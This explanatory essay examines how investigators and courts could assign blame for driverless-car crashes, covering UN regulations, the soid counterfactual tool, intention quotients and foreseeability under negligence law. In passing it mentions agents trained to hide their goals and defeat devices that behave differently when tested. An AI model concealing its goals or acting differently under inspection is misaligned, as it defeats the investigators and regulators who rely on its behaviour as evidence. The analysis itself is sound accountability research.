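In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can adopt in whole or in part. The other is a regulation for type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within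 six months. That period was still running in early December 2026.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), both texts rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main provisions of the draft technical regulation, and explaining individual decisions is not among them. An explanation method would therefore matter mostly as evidence in a safety case.

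The value of that evidence depends on who checks it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants crash reports to state whether the car was outside its approved operating conditions, whether a relevant system failed, and whether a remote operator was involved. An investigator could establish all three without knowing the car's goals.

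End-to-end systems are the hardest to supply a chain of causes for. They are on the agenda of a UN working group meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

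## Can investigators tell an accident from a reckless or deliberate design?

A chain of causes shows how a crash happened, but a court may also want to know how much blame the vehicle's design deserves. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated crash to show how an investigator might find out.

A self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, which would keep it out of the self-driving car's path. The self-driving car enters the junction, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault because it didn't have the right of way, but how serious the fault is depends on why it entered.

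### Three designs and one crash

The researchers trained three versions of the driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn points. The "standard" version earned points for speed and lost many for crashing, but it could move without the right of way when this was safe. The "impatient" version earned 2,000 points for finishing its trip and lost nothing for a collision. The "pathological" version, which someone staging crashes to defraud insurers might want, earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

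All three versions drive into the junction, and there is a plausible explanation for each. The standard car relied on the turn signal, as many human drivers would. The impatient car went ahead regardless of the risk. The pathological car causes crashes when it can and otherwise drives on, and it can't cause a crash with a car that is about to turn right.

Judson and colleagues point out that the same explanation would fit both the standard and the pathological car: going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Because the word "goal" obscures how the two cars differ, an intent-based explanation in this form would not distinguish the most innocent design from the worst one.

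The sentence may even be false for the pathological car, because the researchers gave it 100 points in training for entering an occupied junction with another vehicle in range, whether or not that was safe.

Judson and colleagues separate the designs with two counterfactual questions about the moment when the car moved off. They expected these answers:

| Design | Could a different turn signal have kept the car waiting? | If it had arrived first, and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
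|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Only the standard car's decision depends on the signal. The second question tests for baiting, in which the car holds back at an empty junction so that the other car will pull out in front of it. If the answer to the first question is yes, an investigator can skip the second.

### How soid works

The researchers built a tool called soid (SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions) to answer such questions from a car's code and driving log.

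The investigator first picks the critical moment from the log. soid turns the log entries for that moment into equations, such as

other car's position = 1.376 and other car's signal = right

These equations describe what the car's software registered, which may differ from what was on the road.

The investigator then changes the facts, either by replacing one value with another, such as 1.376 with 1.250, or by allowing any position from 1.0 to 1.5, which covers a family of scenarios. soid excludes the real scenario from the family so that the answer depends only on hypothetical ones.

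Next, soid translates the code into logic by symbolic execution, which runs the program on placeholders instead of particular numbers. Suppose the program reaches the instruction "if the other car is signalling right, go". If the changed facts allow several signals, soid follows both the branch where the condition is true and the one where it is false, and records what leads to each. This produces a formula that links every permitted input to a decision. Starting from one moment in a log keeps the formula manageable, because soid can ignore any part of the program that the scenario rules out.

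Finally, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether any values can make a formula true) answers one of three kinds of question:

- **Did** the car decide to move, given the logged facts?
- **Might** it have stayed put in at least one of the changed scenarios?
- **Would** it have moved in all of them?

For a "would" question, the solver checks whether

(changed facts and not the real facts and the code's logic) → behaviour

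is true for all possible values. For a "might" question, it searches for a single set of values that satisfies the conditions and produces the behaviour. When it finds one, the investigator sees those values and can use them to frame the next question. A failed "would" question also produces a concrete counterexample.

Using a solver is more thorough than running the software on sample scenarios. An engineer who tried ten positions between 1.0 and 1.5 could miss a narrow band in which the car behaves differently, whereas the solver covers every value the program can represent.

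The investigator decides when to stop asking questions and how much blame the answers justify. In *soid*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues describe a web interface that lets a lawyer use a slider to choose the moment to examine and menus to change the facts, without writing any logic.

soid has no model of how the world responds to the car. It can establish that the car would have decided to wait, but not that waiting would have prevented the collision. A court would need other evidence for that link.

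### What soid found

The researchers ran the tool on the three designs in a simple traffic simulator. These were the main results, with times averaged over ten runs on a workstation:

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 seconds |
| Might it have stayed put if the signal were different? | Yes | No | No | 8 seconds |
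| Might it have stayed put if the signal, the other car's position or both were different? | Yes | No | Yes | 2.3 to 4.7 minutes |

The first answer rules out some innocent explanations, such as a brake failure that let the car roll forward. The combination of the second and third answers is different for each design, so the method can tell the designs apart.

However, the standard car's last answer, to the baiting question, is "yes", though the researchers had predicted "no". This is probably because the query let the signal vary as well as the position, so the standard car may have stayed put because of the signal. The experiment therefore didn't test for baiting quite as they had described.

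Inferring a malicious design from "no, yes" also needs care, because waiting at a junction is usually courteous. Suppose a software fault made a car treat any vehicle already in the junction as one that was leaving it. The car would enter whatever the signal, but might wait if the other vehicle were further back. It would match the pathological pattern even though nobody wanted a crash.

soid can examine a whole program and not just the learned part of it. In a second test, Judson and colleagues used a program that classifies people's diabetes risk from their height and weight. It expected metric units but received pounds and inches, so it wrongly classified someone as low risk. The learned decision tree inside it was correct, and a method that looked only at the tree would have found nothing wrong. In about four seconds, soid found a weight at which the program would have returned "high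 risk". Driving software could fail in the same way if a planner expected metres per second and received miles per hour.

The questions could also help divide blame between companies. The researchers describe, but did not run, another scenario in which a pedestrian walks out against the signal from behind a turning truck. A computer that manages the junction mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a warning. The car's own sensors then identify the pedestrian, but too late to avoid a collision. An investigator would ask whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. Much of the blame belongs with the junction computer if both answers are yes, but its mistake made little difference if both are no.

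Judson and colleagues write that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a human, because the car, unlike a human, cannot lie. Their proof shows only that the answer follows from the code and the log. It doesn't show that the company handed over the code that was running during the crash, or that nobody altered the log. The researchers acknowledge this and mention defeat devices, programs that behave differently when tested.

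The tool also slows down sharply as the inputs become more complex. Allowing a range of positions instead of a few turn signals increased the number of paths through the program from 3 to 19 and made the analysis take 20 to 30 times as long. Driving software handles many such quantities at once. Adding a third car that had no bearing on the decision doubled the running time, even though it added no paths. The tool also assumes that a program always makes the same decision from the same inputs, and it doesn't support deep neural networks.

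### Measuring how close a car comes to the worst driving

An overlapping team, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, developed a method that does include a model of the world. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) represents traffic as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the car in each, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. It represents the car's software as a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

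The investigator chooses an event, such as hitting a pedestrian. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates three probabilities of reaching that event from a given state:

- P(max), if the car always took the actions most likely to bring the event about;
- P(min), if it always took the actions least likely to do so;
- P(car), if it followed its actual policy.

The method gets two measures from these:

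scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The scope of agency is how much the car's choices could change the probability of the event. The intention quotient places the car's policy on a scale from 0 (the policy least likely to cause the event) to 1 (the policy most likely to cause it).

Suppose that shortly before a collision, P(max) is 0.9, P(min) is 0.1 and P(car) is 0.7. The scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A moment later the car brakes, but by now a collision is likely whatever it does:

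| | P(max) | P(min) | P(car) | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moment | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Later moment | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

To combine the two moments, the method weights each quotient by its scope:

(0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.65

A plain average would be 0.5. The weighting gives the car less credit for braking when it could no longer change much.

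The investigator also needs thresholds. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing a conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. A quotient between those values is not enough evidence either way.

By these thresholds, the earlier moment in the example alone is evidence that the car intended the collision. When the later moment is included, the average scope of 0.5 just meets its threshold, but the quotient of 0.65 supports no conclusion. The result depends on when the sequence ends. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand, and they would also have to agree on when the sequence starts and ends.

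The quotient also depends on which policies the car is compared with. A car that never moves would be the safest, so the researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If a stricter view of realistic driving raised P(min) in the earlier moment from 0.1 to 0.5, the quotient would fall from 0.75 to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, even though the car drove the same way.

### The pedestrian behind the truck

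In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck had blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The car never exceeds 5 metres per second (about 11 mph). The model has about 120,000 states.

For the crash itself, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was only 0.18, meaning that the most dangerous and the safest driving differed by 18 percentage points on average. The result was therefore inconclusive.

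It then generated counterfactual scenarios. A human expert can propose these, for example by imagining that the car had driven more slowly, or a program can vary chosen facts within set limits. Here, a program varied the slippery stretch of road, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. It added scenarios five at a time. With 21 sequences, including the original, the average scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84. The researchers concluded that the car showed evidence of intending to hit the pedestrian. The calculation took just over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

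They repeated the analysis for two other designs. The thesis reveals how they had built all three:

| Design | Sequences analysed | Scope | Quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence of no intent |

The method ranked the three designs correctly, but the researchers had created the designs to illustrate the method, so the test was easy. According to the thesis, a proper validation would compare the results with people's judgments of what each car was trying to do.

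The finding of intent also relies on scenarios that didn't happen. According to the thesis, scope is generally high when the road is less slippery and the truck is gone. The analysis therefore shows that the car's design is dangerous, but not that the design made much difference in this crash, where a careful car might also have hit the pedestrian. The company could use the 0.18 in its defence. A court might find that figure more useful than the quotient, because it roughly indicates the reduction in risk that better driving could have achieved.

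Recklessness is harder to identify. The thesis says that negligence and recklessness can produce middling quotients, and the design that ignores the pedestrian scored 0.53. But the method treats a middling score as "not enough evidence", even after 100 sequences with plenty of scope. The thesis also says that a car that intends an event might score below the maximum because, for example, its training was incomplete or the event conflicted with another goal. A score of 0.53 could therefore come from a careless design or from a malicious one that was badly trained.

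The scale contributes to this problem. The thesis proves that a car's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for causing it. The cautious car therefore scores 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian, which a company could present as evidence of care. The reckless car takes no account of the pedestrian, yet it scores 0.47 for avoiding and 0.53 for hitting them, as if it were pursuing both aims.

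Two details of the case study's definition of a collision would cause problems in court. Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as occurring whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. The "or" is probably a slip for "and", since otherwise a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the same lane would count as hit. Even with "and", stopping 4 metres short of a pedestrian would count as a collision.

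The other detail is the stopping rule, under which the program keeps adding scenarios until it can draw a conclusion or reaches a limit. This gives it repeated chances to reach a conclusion. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would be easier to defend.

### What each method needs

Policy graphs, soid and the intention quotient differ most in what an investigator must have before starting.

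| | Policy graph | soid | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the car | Recordings of its driving | Source code and a driving log | Its policy |
| Work for the analyst | Choose predicates and goals | Choose changed facts and a behaviour | Model the traffic and choose an event |
| Result | Probability that the car will fulfil a goal | What the car did, might or would decide | How close its driving comes to the most dangerous possible |
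| Situations the car never met | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the model includes them |
| Deep neural networks | Can be observed like any other driver | Not supported | Need translating into a policy first |

With enough recordings and a predicate for other cars' turn signals, a policy graph could show that the standard car often waits and the impatient car doesn't. Investigators can use soid to find the same difference from a single log, but they need the company's code.

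An investigator without the code could try to reconstruct a policy from recordings and then calculate its intention quotient. The thesis suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour. It warns that the reconstruction would have to be accurate before anyone used it to assign responsibility. It also notes that researchers have trained agents to hide their goals, and such an agent could mislead this analysis.

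Neural networks are the main obstacle to using either soid or the intention quotient after a real crash. Judson and colleagues propose adding existing tools for verifying neural networks to soid. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would need an efficient way to translate a network into a policy, at least for the relevant states. The 2025 thesis repeats this requirement, calls its case study a "simple toy example" and leaves more challenging applications to future work.

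One way to translate the network into a policy would be to render each state of the traffic model in a simulator, feed the images to the network and record its actions. This is feasible for 120,000 states. But the resulting policy would describe how the network responds to simulated images, and the company could argue that it responds differently to real ones. A network that uses several seconds of video would be harder to translate, because its action would also depend on earlier states.

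### Can software have an intent?

One objection is that none of these cars had intentions. Judson and colleagues largely accept this for present systems, which they describe as "fancy toasters" acting on behalf of a person or company that can answer for them. They avoid the question of whether a computer could ever have a real intention.

Judson and colleagues reply that courts can't observe a human's intention either. A court establishes the facts and decides whether the person acted consistently with having a purpose. An investigator can treat software in the same way, and a court can then hold a company responsible for releasing a car that drives as if it meant to cause harm. Judson and colleagues think the distinction between accidental and intended harm is worth keeping because victims care about it. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes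 between being stumbled over and being kicked".

The reply is a good defence of drawing conclusions from behaviour, but the comparison with people has a weakness, because software can fail in ways that no person would. When a court concludes that a driver meant to hit someone, it relies on long experience of how people act, and people rarely accelerate towards a pedestrian by mistake.

In one example from the thesis, a car's perception system misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. The car speeds up to 80 in every slow zone, so the intention quotient gives evidence of intentional speeding, even though the car is following the limit it detected. The thesis defends this result on the grounds that the flaw is systematic and has the same effect on other road users as deliberate speeding.

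Speeding is equally dangerous whether a company programmed it or a faulty sign reader caused it, but the blame differs because only the first company chose to have its cars speed. soid could distinguish the two cases because it works from what the software registered. If the sign reader had misread a limit of 30 as 80, the log would contain 80, and the investigator could ask whether the car would have slowed down if the log had contained 30.

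Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only evidence of intentional behaviour, because they accept that intending something involves believing your actions will bring it about, and their model contains no beliefs. The thesis adds that an agent acting at random could produce the same behaviour by chance. It also suggests adjusting the thresholds to suit the standard of proof, with a stricter one for criminal cases. A stricter threshold would make findings of intent rarer, but no threshold corresponds to "beyond a reasonable doubt", because neither a quotient nor an intention value is the probability that the car had the intention.

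Judson and colleagues warn that human terms such as "intent" can lead people to credit machines with morality and common sense, and they expect that the law may develop separate terms for machines. Until it does, an expert witness could describe the calculation instead, for example by saying "On average, the car's driving was 86% of the way from the safest to the most dangerous." This is clumsier than "the car meant to hit her", but the jury would know what the expert had measured.

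### When the defendant is a company

The distinction may not matter for compensation, because strict product liability does not depend on the reasons for a decision, and all three cars entered the junction without the right of way.

Intent matters more for punishment. Judson and colleagues observe that laws penalising an unintentional offence almost always penalise the intentional version too, usually with the harshest penalty available. But a penalty for a driverless car's conduct falls on a company, so the court has to connect the car's apparent intent with the intent of the people who built it.

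Judson and colleagues suggest starting from the law on employers, who are usually responsible for what their staff do on their behalf and have to prepare them for the job. A company would likewise have to design and train its software adequately. They leave open the harder questions of whether a court should be harsher when both the company and the car show intent, and whether the car's behaviour matters only as a measure of success if the company meant harm. They also leave open what a court should do when a software fault makes a car behave as if it meant harm, while the company's documents show that the company wanted the opposite.

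In the last case, the documents should be better evidence of the company's intent. In the pathological design, for example, an investigator who found the line of code that awards 500 points for a collision would hardly need two counterfactual questions to work out what the designer wanted. The questions are more useful when there is no such line, or when the investigator wants to check whether the finished car behaves as its designers planned.

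Few companies would reward collisions, but all of them have to decide how much delay to accept for safety. Real disputes are therefore more likely to be about whether a car was standard or impatient. A soid query about the turn signal directly distinguishes the two, while the intention quotient was inconclusive for the reckless design it was applied to.

Even a clear answer about the car doesn't show what the company knew or intended. The impatient car's developers may have known that it ignored turn signals and released it anyway, or they may never have tested it at a junction like this one. soid would give the same answers in both cases. But developers can also ask these questions about their software before releasing it. If they did, and found that no turn signal would make the car wait, they could hardly call the crash an accident. If they didn't, the court would have to decide whether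 a reasonable company would have done so.

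## Was the harm foreseeable, and can an explanation show it?

What a reasonable company would have tested depends on what it should have foreseen. In disputes about driverless cars, the word "foreseeable" can refer to three different questions:

| Question | Where it comes from | In the stop-sign crash |
|---|---|---|
| Would a reasonable actor have anticipated the risk of harm? | Negligence law | Would a careful company expect a car that rolls through stop signs to injure someone? |
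| Could the developer have anticipated what its system would do? | Negligence and product liability law | Would testing have shown that the network had learned to roll through them? |
| Is this a traffic situation that the car has to be able to handle? | Vehicle regulations and engineering standards | Do cyclists arrive from the right often enough to count? |

Any developer would know that cyclists cross junctions, but it may not have known that its network had learned to roll through stop signs.

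### What negligence law asks

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. As Zipursky explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (2009), its definition of negligence weighs three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of taking precautions. This puts into words the burden-probability-loss test, which Judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge. An actor is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

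burden < probability × loss

Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down. Slowing down costs $50 and reduces the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so a driver who does not slow down is negligent.

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, a court uses the probability and loss that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, not figures known only in hindsight. A risk can be foreseeable even if the actor never thought of it. Zipursky notes that under the Restatement, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. For a car company, those steps are mostly testing.

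Foreseeability also comes up in two other parts of a negligence claim, one of which is duty. Some judges have dismissed claims by ruling that the defendant owed no duty to guard against an unforeseeable harm. The Restatement rejects this practice because it takes the decision away from the jury, and Steenson (2023) reviews how several states have responded.

The other part is proximate cause. Under the Restatement, a careless actor is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky relays the standard example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off, so he isn't liable for the injured foot. Similarly, if a car rolls through a stop sign and a dead branch falls on it a block later, injuring a passenger, a full stop would have prevented the injury by delaying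 the car, but the injury didn't result from the risks that make rolling through stop signs careless.

English law has a similar starting point. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), summarised in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeably injuring anyone their conduct closely affects.

To show what a developer should know about its own system, *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the Restatement's volume on product liability, which treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) adds that foreseeability depends on what was predictable when the company created or sold the system. That date is hard to determine for a car whose software changes every few weeks. A court could reasonably treat each update as a new release, and the company would then have to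 take account of everything the fleet had done before that update.

### What regulators count as foreseeable

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, where a human driver must be ready to take over. Under the regulation, such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), this wording implies that some risk will remain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying this rule. An assessor has to work out which collisions are foreseeable and preventable, and then show that the car avoids a collision in all the relevant scenarios.

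The engineering standard IEEE 2846 defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". An overview by its working group, IEEE (2022), lists what a developer must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a pedestrian might emerge from behind a parked bus.

It is harder to agree on the pedestrian speeds a car should allow for. In the studies the working group reviewed, average walking speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s. The highest speed for a jaywalker was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past every parked van, but one that assumed 1.5 m/s would not be ready for a running child.

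One way to choose the numbers comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They used 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers, in which a car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. They then set a rate below which an event no longer counts as foreseeable, such as once in ten hours (0.1 per hour), and looked for the range of braking that satisfies

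encounters per hour × share of encounters outside the range = chosen rate

Here, 20.6 × 0.0049 ≈ 0.1, so the developer may disregard the most extreme 0.49% of cases. To find where those cases begin, the researchers tried two statistical methods. One fits a smooth curve to all the data, and the other fits a curve only to the hardest 10% of braking. The hardest foreseeable braking, in metres per second squared (m/s²), was:

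| An event is foreseeable if it happens at least | Curve fitted to all the data | Curve fitted to the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 | 2.34 |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 | 3.36 |

If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², that counts as foreseeable under one of the four figures and unforeseeable under the other three. Under a German rule that IEEE's overview cites, the developer would have to allow for braking of 10 m/s². The 100-hour figures are extrapolated from only 63 hours of data.

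Even an event that occurs once in 100 hours of driving is frequent for a fleet. A thousand robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would encounter 100 such events every day, so the company could hardly argue in court that they were unforeseeable.

### What a careful human driver could have prevented

Regulators decide whether a collision was preventable by comparing the car with a simulated human driver. De Gelder and Op den Camp's simulated driver takes 0.92 seconds to react on average and brakes at up to 6 m/s². They call a collision preventable if this driver would avoid it at least half the time. For example, if the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² until it has lost 85% of its speed, a collision is preventable when that car was initially travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) but not at 30 m/s (67 mph).

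Regulation 157 offers two driver models as guidance. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real incidents in the United States in which another car cut in and the human driver braked just in time. They removed the human's braking from each recording and let the models respond instead.

The "competent and careful" model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 incidents in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. It waits until the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes a fixed 1.15 seconds to react, no matter how abruptly the other car is moving. The other model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 incidents and once braked for a car two lanes away.

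The comparison favors human drivers, because the researchers chose incidents in which people had avoided a collision. But it shows that the two benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about whether the same crash was preventable. When they do, a company would naturally prefer the more lenient one.

Human benchmarks are about to matter more because the new UN regulation for fully automated driving requires performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as No. 185. But Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to compare its cars with human drivers across all conditions.

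### Why a list of causes doesn't settle foreseeability

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (2025), Kraus, Boggess and colleagues argue that neither explanations nor numerical limits can settle whether a harm was foreseeable. In their example, a car is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood when a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. The car keeps going and kills the child.

An explanation method could list the inputs that mattered most, such as the parked cars, the clear lane and the ball. A counterfactual might show that the car would have braked if it had classified the ball as a warning. Neither would show whether a reasonable company would have expected the child. Kraus and colleagues call the remaining judgement "extremely subjective", because the reader of the explanation has to decide who was responsible for the causes it identifies and how to divide the liability.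 Montese and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that only reveal influential inputs. But their policy graphs don't show whether the harm was foreseeable either, since an intention value estimates what the car will do, not how likely it is to hurt someone or what preventing the injury would cost.

The objection is accurate, but leaving the judgement to the reader is not obviously a defect. Under the Restatement, the jury decides what was foreseeable unless the case is so clear that reasonable people couldn't disagree, so an explanation that included a conclusion about foreseeability would intrude on the jury's role.

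Kraus and colleagues object to numerical limits of the kind used with IEEE 2846. They say that developers derive the limits from simulations, which may leave out real dangers, and adjust them for how often something happens but not for how much it matters. They also object that the limits don't account for human emotions and classify every event as either inside or outside. In the ball example, they conclude that this approach would label the child's death unforeseeable if no simulation had included such an event.

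Part of this criticism is too harsh. IEEE's overview uses a pedestrian who might jump into the road as an introductory example, and its scenarios include people the car can't yet see. De Gelder and Op den Camp derived their limits from real traffic. But the point about frequency also applies to their method. It would treat a plastic bag and a child the same if each appeared once in a thousand hours, whereas under negligence law, each probability would be multiplied by the harm.

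The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, according to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*. A developer could assume correct limits on how fast children run and still release a car that doesn't recognise children.

### A calculation for two crashes

Kraus and colleagues propose using the burden-probability-loss test instead. They apply it to the neighbourhood crash and to a second crash, in which a ball and a child appear on a busy highway while the car is driving below the speed limit.

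The method begins with a standard for how a reasonable automated vehicle would behave. One expert assembles scenarios of a particular kind, such as lane changes, in varied traffic and weather. Another checks that the set is realistic and complete. For example, it should include two cars merging at the same moment, but not a plane landing on the highway. The driving system then chooses its actions in each scenario, and the experts revise the set and the behaviour until they consider both reasonable.

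The burden is how much more the reasonable vehicle's course of action would have cost than the real car's. In the neighbourhood, carrying on cost 9,000, counting travel time and safety. Stopping abruptly would have cost 37,000, because it delays and jolts the passenger, so the burden is 28,000. On the highway, carrying on cost 36,000. Stopping abruptly would have cost 1,914,000, because a car behind would run into the braking car and might kill its passenger, so the burden is 1,878,000.

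The probability depends on when it is measured, which should be late enough for the car to predict the crash but early enough to prevent it. Kraus and colleagues call this period the "zone of potential" and choose three seconds before the neighbourhood crash and two seconds before the highway crash. For the loss, they use the National Safety Council's average costs: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash without injury.

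| | Neighbourhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the child dies | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of a serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Verdict | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The neighbourhood loss, for example, is 0.6 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100. (The last term charges for a crash even when there isn't one, but removing it changes neither verdict.)

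The numbers are illustrative. Kraus and colleagues present the whole method as a set of open research problems and have not tested it on real crashes.

### What the calculation really decides

"Unforeseeable" is the wrong word for the highway crash. According to the table, two seconds before the crash there was a 60% chance that the child would be killed or seriously injured. One second before it, Kraus and colleagues put the chance of death at 100%. The expected loss is then 1,869,000, which is still 9,000 less than the burden, so the method would classify a certain death as unforeseeable.

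This happens because the burden-probability-loss test normally decides whether someone breached their duty of care. Foreseeability is one of its inputs, since a court needs the foreseeable likelihood and severity of the harm to calculate the expected loss. The calculation shows that the car in the neighbourhood failed to take a precaution worth taking, and that on the highway the burden of the precaution would have outweighed the expected harm it prevented. A company could use the highway result in its defence, but it would be claiming that its car acted reasonably, not that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

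The highway verdict also depends on an assumption about the passenger. The figure of 1,914,000 appears to consist of one death (1,869,000) plus 45,000 for delay and discomfort, so braking seems to kill the passenger for certain. If braking instead kills the passenger with probability *p*, the burden is

45,000 + *p* × 1,869,000 − 36,000

The burden is less than the expected loss of 868,190 whenever *p* is below about 46%. If the passenger has a 10% chance of dying and otherwise suffers a serious injury, which is still pessimistic for a rear-end collision, the burden is 341,700 and the verdict is reversed. Putting a higher value on life would hardly change the 46% threshold, because both the burden and the expected loss depend on that value.

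It is also unclear whether the passenger's death belongs in the burden. Perry notes that the traditional formula leaves out what a precaution costs third parties. If the passengers in the bus example are doctors on their way to a hospital, slowing down also deprives patients of care worth $480. The total cost is then $530, more than the $500 benefit, but the driver would still be negligent under the formula. If a court treated a robotaxi's passenger as a third party, the highway burden would drop to 9,000. Perry considers leaving out such costs a mistake, and a rule that left out the passenger's life would be hard to defend.

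Regulation 157 sets a simpler rule for the systems it covers. A car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. The rule doesn't require anyone to assign a value to the life of the child or the passenger.

Another problem is that the burden comes partly from the manufacturer's own reward function, the scoring system that trains the car. A company that penalised delay and hard braking 42 times as heavily would raise the neighbourhood burden from 28,000 to 1,176,000, and the child's death would become "unforeseeable". The legal test concerns the burden of a precaution on a reasonable actor, so the heavy penalties a company chose should not count in its favour. Kraus and colleagues recognise that rewards and losses need a common scale. Somebody outside the company would have to set it by pricing delay and discomfort, and the price of one hard stop would surely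 be far below $28,000.

The choice of moment has a large effect as well. Keeping each burden fixed, the expected losses at the four moments for which Kraus and colleagues give probabilities are:

| Seconds before the crash | Neighbourhood loss (burden 28,000) | Highway loss (burden 1,878,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| 3 | 1,162,965 | 379,480 |
| 2 | 1,527,600 | 868,190 |
| 1 | 1,869,000 | 1,869,000 |

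In the neighbourhood example, the verdict depends on whether the probability is calculated from four seconds before the accident or three. Kraus and colleagues choose three because the car can't predict the accident any earlier. But the car was already speeding before the ball appeared, and a probability calculated from the first glimpse of the ball leaves out that mistake, which is the most obvious one. A careful driver slows down on a street where children live because a child might appear, without waiting for a sign of one.

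### A reasonable vehicle or a reasonable driver?

Kraus and colleagues have good reasons not to compare the car with a person. A car can predict the movement of fast traffic better than a human can, so it may deserve more blame than a human driver would for a crash at high speed. But it may have trouble interpreting a cyclist's attempt to make eye contact before crossing.

Their alternative could be too lenient on the industry. If a vehicle that follows the reasonable standard can't handle a situation, they would treat that situation as unforeseeable for all automated vehicles and excuse the car involved. If no company's cars could interpret eye contact, no company would be responsible for hitting cyclists as a result. Sartor and colleagues describe the opposite expectation, that an automated vehicle should be as safe as a human performing the same task. Comparing vehicles with humans exposes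 weaknesses that all automated vehicles share.

A court could use both standards, requiring at least what a careful person would have done and more where the car's abilities allow it. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes to make the human standard measurable with a list, based partly on the UK Highway Code, of the skills a careful driver would show in each scenario. This had not yet been demonstrated in simulation when the paper was published.

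### What an explanation can contribute

An explanation can supply some of the facts needed to apply the foreseeability test. For the neighbourhood crash, the most useful facts would be what the car predicted, when it predicted it, and what else it could have done.

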